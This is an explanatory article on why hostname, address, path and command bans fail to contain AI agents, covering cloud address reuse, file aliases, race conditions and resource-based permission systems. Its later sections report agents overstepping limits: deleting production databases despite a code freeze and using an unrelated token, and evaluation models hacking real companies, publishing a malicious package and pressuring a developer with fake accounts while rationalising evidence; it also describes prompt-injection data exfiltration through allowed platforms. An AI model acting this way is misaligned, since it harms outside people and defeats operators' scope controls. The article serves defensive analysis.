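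Large websites use many addresses by design. OONI notes that Akamai, another CDN, returns different addresses depending on where the lookup comes from. An operator who builds a list by looking up a hostname in Madrid may miss the address an agent gets in Virginia. A ban can also block too much and too little at the same time. Habib and colleagues list four Squarespace addresses that each serve about 9.7 million domains, probably because Squarespace publishes the same sites at all four. Banning one of them to stop a single site would affect millions of others, and the agent could still reach the banned site through the other three.

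An organisation may also spread its systems across several providers. A company could run invoicing in its own building, keep backups with Amazon and put its public website behind Cloudflare. No single range covers all three, and a registry of address holders may list only the provider.

Some targets move to escape a ban. Barnes and colleagues cite research that found blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no lasting effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. In Spain, a 2021 ruling let LaLiga and the telecoms company Telefónica send providers new blocking lists every week without first notifying the court, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A company's own invoicing server is easier to ban because nobody moves it to evade the ban, but its administrators still have to tell whoever maintains the list when its address changes.

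Barnes and colleagues judge a block by four criteria: who it affects, whether it also stops unrelated services, how easily the target can avoid it, and whether it weakens security. An address block does well on security because the filter doesn't have to decrypt anything, but it tends to stop unrelated services and the target can easily avoid it. They recommend filtering at an endpoint of the connection where possible, since software there can see the hostname, the path and the content. Governments often can't do this because they don't control people's computers, but an operator usually controls the machine an agent runs on.

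They also recommend telling the endpoint promptly that a block has occurred. An agent that sees only a failed connection may mistake the block for a fault and look for another route to the same server. With an explicit refusal, the agent can at least tell that the operator has put the target off limits.

Range bans work best inside a network that the operator controls. If administrators put all finance systems, and nothing else, in 10.0.5.0/24, a ban on that range blocks only finance systems. It also covers new finance systems automatically, as long as administrators keep to this arrangement and don't give those systems addresses outside the range.

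### Addresses that change hands

Cloud companies rent out servers by the hour or less, many with a public address. When a customer gives up a server, its address normally returns to a pool and the company assigns it to someone else. A ban on that address can then block the new customer's permitted service while the prohibited target remains reachable at a different address.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) measured the effects of address reuse in one of Amazon's cloud regions. Over 101 days from March 2021, the researchers started more than 3 million servers and received 1.5 million different addresses, about 56% of the available pool. They found 5,446 domains open to takeover because references to an address remained after its owner had stopped using it. Of these domains, 23 were among the thousand most popular.

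Addresses can change hands quickly. Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* that Amazon picks addresses more or less at random and waits only 30 minutes before reusing one. In IT Brew (2022), Pauley described a change every 30 minutes as the worst case. References to old owners last much longer. Pauley and colleagues studied three years of traffic that reached addresses after their previous owners had left, and fitted the lifetimes of these outdated references with a curve whose time scale is about 180 days.

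How fast a denylist goes out of date depends on which addresses it lists. An address that a company has held for ten years will probably keep its owner much longer than one attached to a temporary server. If each listed address had a 1% chance of changing owner each day, independently of the others, about 37% (0.99^100) would still belong to the owners the operator had in mind after 100 days.

Reuse can do more harm on an allowlist. If the operator permits the address of a supplier's cloud server and the supplier later gives up that server, the agent may send data meant for the supplier to whoever gets the address next. The 2022 study's servers received more than 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and people's locations.

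In *Cloud Squatting*, Pauley and McDaniel recommend that organisations reserve their addresses, bring their own to the cloud, or use IPv6 addresses, which are so plentiful that providers never need to reuse them. These steps are up to the server's owner. Pauley and McDaniel also advise organisations to refer to servers through the DNS instead of copying addresses into their settings. An agent's operator can do the same by listing the hostname and having the proxy look up the address for each connection. That keeps the list current as long as the server's owner keeps the DNS records up to date.

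### Permitting a shared platform

An allowlist entry for a shared address can permit more than the operator intended. If the operator permits 203.0.113.10 so that the agent can read the manuals, the agent can also reach invoicing. Permitting a hostname instead of the address solves the problem in this case, but many hostnames are also shared. For example, thousands of unrelated people publish code at github.com, so permitting it for one project permits every other account there.

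PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, warns in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that an attacker who plants instructions in something an agent reads may be able to receive stolen data through an account on a permitted platform, without using a suspicious domain. Its examples are GitHub, Google Docs, the npm registry of JavaScript packages, and wildcards for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. PromptArmor advises operators to permit only the exact customer hostname the agent needs for its job.

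That works only when the hostname identifies the customer. On other platforms, the distinguishing name comes later in the request, so a filter that checks only the TLS name misses it. The examples below use an imaginary company, Acme.

| Service | Identifier to permit | What the filter must read |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure website | hostname: `acme.azurewebsites.net` | the TLS name |
| Amazon storage | bucket: `acme-manuals.s3.amazonaws.com` | the TLS name, if the bucket is in the hostname |
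| GitHub web page | account and repository: `github.com/acme/manuals` | the decrypted path |
| Google Forms | the form's ID | the decrypted path |
| npm | package name, plus the account when publishing | the decrypted path and login credential |

Even these identifiers have aliases. Amazon's storage also accepts links with the bucket name in the path, after a general hostname such as s3.amazonaws.com. If an operator permits that hostname and the filter can't read paths, the agent can use any bucket it has permission to open. GitHub serves raw files from raw.githubusercontent.com, so a rule for one repository has to cover its path on that host as well. One of GitHub's APIs takes the repository's name in the body of the request, so a filter that reads only hostnames and paths will miss it. For services like these, it may be simpler to give the agent a tool that can open only the permitted repository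 than to recognise every form of network request.

An agent that is allowed to read but not write can still send data out. A filter could permit GET requests, which normally fetch a page, and refuse requests that upload data. But PromptArmor points out that a link to a Google Form can contain answers, so fetching the link can send them out. A request to an approved service may also store the company's data in an attacker's account if the attacker supplies the login. To prevent this, the proxy can remove any login the agent sends and add the operator's own.

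Exact customer names can also change owners. An Azure storage account called "test" has the hostname test.blob.core.windows.net, as Trend Micro explains in *It's By Design*. All customers share one set of names, so if the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to claim the name.

An abandoned name can be easier to capture than an abandoned address. According to *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), an attacker who wants a particular address has to keep requesting new ones and hope to receive it, but one who wants a freed name can type it in. The study found no abused domains hosted on Google Cloud, which gives customers random subdomains. An operator who replaces a broad wildcard with one customer's hostname therefore still has to remove the entry when that customer stops using the hostname.

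## Banning files, commands and databases

Hostname and address filters check only network traffic, and an agent with a command line can do damage without sending any. Suppose the maintenance agent now works on the server itself, where /srv/docs holds the manuals and /srv/billing/invoices.db is a database of every invoice. The operator sets the agent's file tool to refuse the database's path. Like a hostname, that path is only one of the names that can lead to the target.

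### One file, several paths

Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS keep a file's contents and permissions under a numbered record called an inode. A directory stores the file's name separately, in a list that pairs names with inode numbers. Two entries can have the same number, in which case the second is called a hard link. The system treats both names equally and does not record which came first.

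A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path, which the system follows whenever a program opens the link. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place. Paths can also be relative, meaning they start from the program's current directory. Some file systems, including the usual ones on Windows and macOS, ignore the difference between capital and small letters.

If the agent is working in /srv/docs, all of these paths could lead to the invoices:

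| Path the agent uses | Why it reaches the invoices | What a tool must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| /srv/billing/invoices.db | it is the banned path | compare the text |
| ../billing/invoices.db | ".." means one directory up | make the path absolute |
| /srv/docs/data/invoices.db | "data" is a symbolic link to /srv/billing | follow the link |
| /mnt/export/invoices.db | /mnt/export is a bind mount of /srv/billing | compare inodes |
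| /home/agent/old.db | it is a hard link to the same file | compare inodes |
| /srv/Billing/Invoices.db | the file system ignores capitals | compare inodes |

A ban on a literal path blocks only one of the file's names. The usual fix is to convert every path to a canonical form before comparing it, by making it absolute, following symbolic links and removing ".." steps. The tool has to do this in the same order as the operating system. For example, if an agent is working in /srv/docs and "data" there is a symbolic link to /srv/billing, the path data/../notes.txt leads to /srv/notes.txt. A filter that removes the ".." before following the link will check /srv/docs/notes.txt instead.

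Comparing canonical paths does not catch hard links or bind mounts, because both can give a file a second absolute path with no symbolic link to resolve. To catch them, the tool has to compare the requested file's inode and device numbers with those of the banned file. It should look up both files' numbers each time. Many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so an inode number recorded last week may no longer belong to the banned file.

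A copy of the invoices has its own inode, and none of these checks will connect it with the original. That doesn't matter if the operator only wants to keep the invoices from changing, but if the operator wants to keep them secret, the copy is as sensitive as the original.

### Paths against labels

Linux developers have argued since at least 2006 about whether security rules should use paths. The argument concerned AppArmor and SELinux, two systems that restrict programs more than ordinary file permissions do. In AppArmor, an administrator lists the paths that each program may use. In SELinux, every file and running program has a label, and the rules allow programs with certain labels to use files with certain labels.

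When AppArmor's developers proposed adding it to the Linux kernel, the main objection was that its rules apply to a file's name rather than to the file itself, according to *The AppArmor debate begins* (2006) on the Linux news site LWN.net. Someone may get around a rule about /etc/shadow, which stores the system's passwords, by creating another name for the file. An SELinux label, by contrast, applies to the file under every name.

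In *Security Anti-Pattern*, Brindle (2006) described a user who may only read /etc/hosts but may write to everything in a home directory. If that directory contains a hard link to /etc/hosts, the user can change the protected file through the link. Brindle also argued that a path-based policy doesn't show which programs can reach a given file, because that depends on links and mounts that may change while the system runs. Moving a file under such a policy also changes its protection, although it is still the same file.

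AppArmor's developers defended path rules. Johansen (2007), in *AppArmor FAQ*, pointed out that administrators already think in paths, so they can read and understand a policy. A path rule can cover a file that doesn't exist yet, and it avoids the work of labelling a large file system and relabelling it when the policy changes. Johansen added that programs depend on names. The login program expects /etc/passwd to lead to a valid list of accounts, so it makes sense to protect whatever file has that name.

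The answer most relevant to agents comes from Crispin Cowan (2006), AppArmor's architect, in *Kernel Summit 2006*, an exchange in LWN's comments. He conceded that several paths to one file would be a problem for a denylist, but said that AppArmor uses an allowlist, so an extra name helps a program only if the policy permits that name too. Labels, he said, have the opposite problem because many files share one label. An administrator who wants to permit only some of those files has to create new labels and rewrite the rules.

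This defence is weaker when the allowlist is broad. Readers of the LWN article pointed out that a text editor needs access to files all over the system, and that many programs need everything in the shared directory /tmp. An alias could appear in any of these places. Cowan's answer to such examples was that whoever created the alias must already have had the privileges to do so. An agent often has those privileges, because it runs under its operator's account and can make links to the operator's files.

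David Lang, another reader of that article, raised the opposite objection. If someone makes the name /etc/shadow refer to a new file, SELinux keeps protecting the old file while other programs use the new one. Banning access to a particular file is different from banning access to whichever file programs use for passwords, and neither method does both. But as another reader replied, changing what /etc/shadow refers to takes administrator rights, whereas an ordinary user may be able to add another name for the password file.

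David Wagner (2007), a Berkeley computer scientist who had worked on an earlier path-based system, thought that both approaches had strengths and that users should choose. He took more seriously the objection that AppArmor did not yet control network connections or messages between programs. A program that can't open a file may be able to get another program to open it.

Linux kept both AppArmor and SELinux. According to AppArmor's current comparison, Ubuntu and Debian use AppArmor by default, while Fedora, Red Hat and, since February 2025, openSUSE use SELinux. AppArmor's developers acknowledge that SELinux still covers more of the kernel, using 217 of the kernel's checkpoints in Linux 6.19 compared with AppArmor's 80.

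When an operator wants to ban a single file, the critics of paths have the better case, because the ban is a denylist with one entry. The operator can still write the rule as a path. As a reply to the AppArmor FAQ noted, SELinux administrators also use paths to find the files they want to label, but the label then goes on the file. Ordinary Unix permissions also belong to the inode. The simplest effective ban may therefore be to run the agent under its own user account, with no permission to open the invoices by any path. This works only if the account doesn't own the file, because an owner can change the permissions back.

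### Checking one file and opening another

The file that a path refers to can also change between the check and the action. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the classic case. A program running with administrator rights has to write to /tmp/X on behalf of an ordinary user. It first confirms that the user may write to that file. Before the program opens it, the user deletes /tmp/X and creates a hard link with the same name to the password file. The program then opens the password file without having checked whether the user may write to it.

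Two conditions have to hold for this to work. The program must refer to the file twice in a way that allows the binding to change, and someone untrusted must be able to change it in between. Bishop and Dilger show that the second condition depends on the whole path. If w(I, x) means that an untrusted user can rebind x during the interval I, then

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

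where ∨ means "or". One directory that strangers can alter is enough to make every path through it unreliable.

The repair uses the system's other way of referring to a file. When a program opens a path, the system returns a file descriptor, a number that leads directly to the open file. Renaming or relinking the path afterwards has no effect on it. A safe file tool for an agent would therefore work in this order:

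1. Open the path, without emptying the file or changing it in any other way.
2. Ask the system for the owner, device and inode of the open file.
3. Compare these with the ban, and close the file if they match.
4. Read or write only through the descriptor, never through the path again.

This is the file-system version of pinning an address against DNS rebinding. Bishop and Dilger found that sendmail, a widely used mail program, looked up a file's permissions by name and later set them by name. An attacker who switched the file in between could make the system's stored passwords readable by everyone. Version 8.7 fixed the problem on systems that could set permissions through a descriptor.

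The repair doesn't work for deletion. Deleting on Unix removes a name from a directory, so the delete call takes a path and has no version that takes an open file. A tool can hold the parent directory open so that only the last part of the path can be redirected, but to be safe it also has to stop anything untrusted from changing that directory.

AppArmor's developers accepted that a file's name could change between lookup and check, but argued that this was harmless because their rules apply only to the name at the time of the check. That reasoning is consistent, but an operator who wants to protect the invoices themselves, whatever the file is named, needs the file descriptor.

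### Why a list of forbidden commands is never complete

Operators often ban commands as well as files. A coding agent's settings might block any command that starts with "rm", the Unix command for deleting files. The agent can still delete the invoices with the search tool "find", which has a delete option, or overwrite them by moving another file to the same path. It can also call the system's delete function from a few lines of Python, or run a colleague's cleanup script. An agent may do any of these without trying to get around the ban, because they are all normal ways to tidy a directory.

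No filter, however clever, can correctly determine for every program whether it would delete the invoices. For any program Q that has nothing to do with the invoices, someone could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then deletes them. The new program deletes the invoices if and only if Q finishes. A filter that was always right could therefore be used to determine whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

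Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Bishop and Dilger use it to show that no tool can find every exploitable gap between check and use without raising false alarms. Their prototype searched programs for two calls that used the same filename, but it compared the text of the arguments, so it missed the match if the programmer had copied the filename into a second variable.

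Useful filters are still possible under the theorem, because a filter can refuse anything it can't analyse. But a command filter that lets an agent do general programming work will either miss some deletions or refuse some harmless programs, and probably both.

An operator can avoid the problem by checking an effect just before it happens. Whatever method a program uses to delete a file, it must send a request to the operating system, which can identify the file, so the check doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

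Even so, the check has to be in the right place. If the invoices belong to a database server, an agent can send the server a command to delete them. The operating system allows the server to change its own file, so a ban on the file has no effect and the database has to enforce the rule. Brindle gives an example of a longer indirect route, in which a trusted backup script writes its queries to a temporary file before sending them to a database. A user with no access to the database could replace that file and make the script send other queries.

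### Rules attached to the resource

Two agent systems from 2026 put rules on resources. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that complete a new task by breaking an existing one, for example by killing a healthy program to free the network port it was using. The system keeps a register of leases. Each lease records a resource's canonical identity, the task and user that hold it, when the lease expires, and how to test whether the task is still healthy.

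When an agent proposes an action, a broker first converts the target to its canonical form, so that different names for the same file or port lead to the same lease. If it can't resolve the target or doesn't recognise the operation, it refuses the action. Otherwise it looks up the leases, checks whether the existing task is healthy and classifies the action's likely effect. It allows harmless actions, though it may limit how much of a shared resource the agent takes. It blocks destructive actions against somebody else's healthy task and offers an alternative, such as another port, unless the agent holds a one-time permission for that resource.

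Zhu and colleagues wrote 60 conflict cases, froze them before the final test, and ran them with two small models. A case counts as safely completed if the agent finishes the new task and the old one survives.

| Protection | Qwen3 0.6B: old task harmed | Qwen3 0.6B: safely completed | Granite 3.3 2B: old task harmed | Granite 3.3 2B: safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 15.0% | 91.7% | 6.7% |
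| Prompt asking the model to preserve existing tasks | 78.3% | 21.7% | 68.3% | 21.7% |
| Denylist of operations | 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 93.3% | 0% | 90.0% |

The denylist prevented all the harm, but only by refusing most of the work. It compared only operation names, so it also blocked harmless operations whose names sounded destructive. LeaseGuard offered a way to continue after 81 refusals, and the models finished the task safely in 73 of those cases. The broker's own decisions took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average, but asking the model for a second choice added one to three seconds.

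These results are more informative about leases than about aliases, because the models picked each action from a short fixed list and couldn't invent an unexpected name for a target. LeaseGuard passed a separate alias test, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an alias it fails to resolve could expose a running task. A command that goes straight to the shell bypasses the broker. An early version also let an agent take over a resource by supplying the existing task's identifier, until the researchers made the broker check the user as well. If a healthy task fails to renew its lease in time, LeaseGuard still lets another task destroy it. The models were tiny by current standards, so the harm rates without protection don't show how a leading model would behave.

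*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) addresses the problem that an agent usually gets either full access to a service or web page or none. For example, to let an agent add one event, a user has to give it access to the whole calendar. AC4A instead attaches each permission to a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year includes its months.

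For every call, a function supplied by the application lists the resources and actions that the call needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. If an agent asks for events from January and February but has permission only for January, AC4A refuses the whole call. The same permissions apply when the agent uses a browser, whereas a rule about a tool called "delete_event" would miss a delete button on a web page. A configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent may not use.

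Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this with a tic-tac-toe game and with a flight booking that involves Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. In the flight booking, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June, whether it used the programming interface or the web page. The researchers chose the requests themselves. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure an error rate.

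AC4A also moves the work of finding aliases to whoever writes the mappings. A card payment may be both one of the last five transactions and one of January's, and the application's author has to decide whether AC4A treats these as overlapping. If a mapping lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will not detect the error. Parts of a web page that no mapping covers stay visible. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to write and maintain mappings the system's most significant practical limitation, because a redesign of the page can silently break them.

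### "Staging" and "production"

Software companies usually run a production environment, which serves customers, and a staging or development environment for testing changes. Operators often tell agents to work only in staging. But each environment is a collection of servers, databases and passwords, and the collections may overlap. For instance, many programs find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. This setting can point to a test copy on one machine and to live customer data on another, but a careless administrator can point both machines to the live data.

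In July 2025, a coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr.AI. The agent was made by Replit, whose users build apps by describing them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it.

Restricting an agent to "development" was a poor safeguard on Replit because development and production originally shared one database, according to a summary of Thom in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. An agent that stayed in the development environment could still have changed customers' data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that after the deletion, Replit began giving each app a separate development database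 by default.

The published accounts don't show that the agent mistook the live database for a test copy. Lemkin had also declared a "code freeze", a ban on all changes, which would have covered the deletion whichever database the agent thought it was using. The shared database probably made the damage possible, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the freeze.

Replit's documentation now says that the agent cannot modify the production database. It also says that when a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted tables and columns. A table or column that the agent deletes in development can therefore still be deleted from production, but only after someone decides to publish.

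The second case is a better example of mistaken identity. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder described the event in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging when a login failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the delete request directly to Railway's API.

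When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model can give a plausible reason that did not affect what it did. But Railway's system makes the mistake easy. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. The delete request applies to the whole volume and removes all its data. Neither Crane nor Railway has published a list of the environments that used this volume, so the agent may have misunderstood how far the deletion would reach or picked the wrong volume.

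The deletion had other causes besides mistaken identity. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions forbade destructive commands, but the passage it quoted afterwards was about commands for git, the program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had used a web request. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could also delete storage. Crane says that Railway offers no way to limit a token to one environment or operation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious.

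Railway later recovered the data, and deletions through its programming interface now take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. That delay helps regardless of what the agent believed about its target. To prevent the mistake itself, a tool would have to ignore the word "staging", query Railway for the environments that use the volume, and block the deletion if production is one of them or if the query returns no answer.

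## One name for two targets in the 2026 security tests

The PocketOS agent deleted live data because, by its own account, it guessed that an identifier led only to staging. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that models in hacking exercises had made a similar mistake on the open internet, attacking a real company whose domain matched the name of their fictional target.

Before releasing a model, developers run these tests to learn how much it could help a criminal. In the usual format, called capture the flag, a tester builds a simulated network, hides secret text on one of its machines, and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. Because the model has been told to attack, the test is safe only if it attacks the right machines.

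### A made-up company with a real domain

Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, built the exercise to find out whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database without permission. Its engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but the check missed a little-known domain that matched this name.

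The model's instructions contained the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the simulated machines. The addresses pointed into the test network, but the name led both to the simulated company there and to the real company on the public internet.

This would have done no harm if the test machines had been offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

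That false statement probably made the collision worse. If there is no internet, any website the model can reach must be part of the simulation, so the model has less reason to check whether the site belongs to the exercise. The internal addresses identified the intended target, but Anthropic says that the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

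OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had also attacked a real website because the site shared a name with the target in one of Irregular's tests. That model, too, had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. It appeared to exploit a basic weakness in the site, and it found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

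Irregular later wrote that the incident involved several of its customers and that their disclosures all concerned the same underlying problem, so the Anthropic and OpenAI reports are not independent examples of a naming error. In one run, a model also went to a different site with a somewhat similar name, where it found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

Attacks like these were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The six runs made up three incidents, and four of the runs were the attacks on this company. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure gives the risk for a model that received the colliding name, because Anthropic's total covers many other exercises and Irregular does not report how many of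 its simulations used this one. The attacks usually came late, often after hundreds of turns, when the logs were already full of permitted hacking.

Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

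### An unclaimed package name and the servers next door

The other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July did not involve a shared company name, but both began with a mistake about identity.

In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the simulated company's files that told new developers to install a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the simulated company's machines to install it. But it had used the real PyPI, where the package stayed online for about an hour and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into its owner's database.

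In this case, the exercise included a package name that no one had registered, so anyone could claim it. A search for existing packages with that name would have found nothing, so the name would have seemed safe. The people who built the exercise could have prevented this by registering the name themselves or supplying a private copy of the registry. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing the package was the intended solution but considers it plausible. If it was, the model used the intended name but in the wrong registry.

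In the other incident, an unreleased research model was attacking a simulated machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets for a replacement. It decided that the servers at neighbouring addresses were there for other contestants, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It broke into one company's systems and stopped when it noticed that the company's cloud account had no connection to the exercise.

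| Model | What it got wrong | Basis for the mistake | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | took a real company for the assigned target | the shared name, and the fact that it could reach the company | accepted that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | took the public package registry for a simulated one | the prompt's claim that there was no internet | considered that it might be real, then returned to the simulation theory |
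| Internal research model | took strangers' servers for other contestants' targets | addresses close to its own target's | eventually stopped |

### How the models handled the evidence

There is limited evidence that newer models judge such situations better. Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic warned in July against drawing firm conclusions because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The September assessment gives more reason for caution. Its researchers replayed the research model's run many times from the point where it had recognised a real company, and the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake.

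Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it wasn't doing the task. Anthropic showed each output from the original run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the rest. For example, it noted that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be wrong, then argued that the certificates securing its connections looked unfamiliar and that the date, 2026, showed the environment was staged. Both the certificates and the date were genuine.

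Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company had the right name and was reachable from the test network. It almost never questioned this assumption, though it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An agent has to determine both whether the target is real and whether it is the one the operator meant. Warning the agent only that the system is live doesn't settle the second question.

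In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

Irregular argues that the name-collision incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have exploited it. This is a reasonable point about capabilities, but the site's weak protection doesn't explain why a model with the correct internal addresses would attack it.

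### The UK tests: a keyword in place of a name

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident between July 25 and 28, 2026, while running seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

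That is about 8% of runs, far above Irregular's rate, but the set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The 10 runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated network. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* describes how the agent then searched GitHub for names associated with the fictional setting and found a project whose name contained a keyword from the test. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer, whose email address shared a term with the network's DNS records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise, but neither was.

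The agent then tried to get malicious code into the project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", though it still treated the developers as part of the test.

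Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents a scope. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not explain how the agents could use the internet. After reading the published prompt, security expert Schneier (2026) concludes in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models seem to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

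Whether that is right depends on how one reads the two lists. If the list of permitted networks is an allowlist, the GitHub project was off limits. If only the denylist of excluded systems counts, the project was open to attack. AISI meant the first reading, and a human tester would almost certainly have read the prompt that way. But a prompt that contains both lists should state whether a target on neither list may be attacked.

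Some prompts also contained an error that, according to AISI, led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Chaos Labs says the prompt wrongly marked the intended entry point as out of scope. A commenter on Schneier's post says this happened because AISI accidentally used the older network's instructions with the newer one. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may push models towards solutions that break the rules, but some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions.

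In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI later studied how Mythos 5 had come to connect the maintainer with the test. When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it repeatedly gave the same weak arguments. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human developers keep such files. In 21%, it cited the resemblance between the project and the theme of the exercise. But a match was to be expected, because the agent had found the project by searching for that theme, and GitHub has so many projects that almost any common keyword will match something.

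Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether better information would stop the attack. They took the agent's summary of its own progress, added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

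Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an August disclosure by Meta about an outside test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. They use both to show that several companies' models have attacked real targets, but do not attribute either case to a shared name.

### Weighing the causes

The best way to separate the possible causes is to rebuild an incident and remove one cause at a time. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* for 96 reported agent incidents of many kinds. They built an offline copy of each incident and a second copy that lacked only the cause named in the report. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause present, and in at most 1% without it. In their version of the Replit deletion, models deleted live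 data in about half the runs when the software's tests used the production database, and in none of 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one.

The evidence from the 2026 security tests is more mixed, but the open network was clearly necessary for the harm. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the AI company Hugging Face. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, and Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some of them.

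The shared name explains why the models attacked this company, but it explains less well why they attacked an outsider at all. The research model found victims through neighbouring addresses, and the UK agent needed only a keyword. If Irregular had chosen a unique name, this company would probably have been safe, but a model that couldn't reach its assigned target might have found someone else's system instead.

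Several of these agents left the exercise after the intended route had failed or seemed closed. Anthropic tested a remedy by giving the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In replays that started just after its target had shut down, the model used the command within four turns every time.

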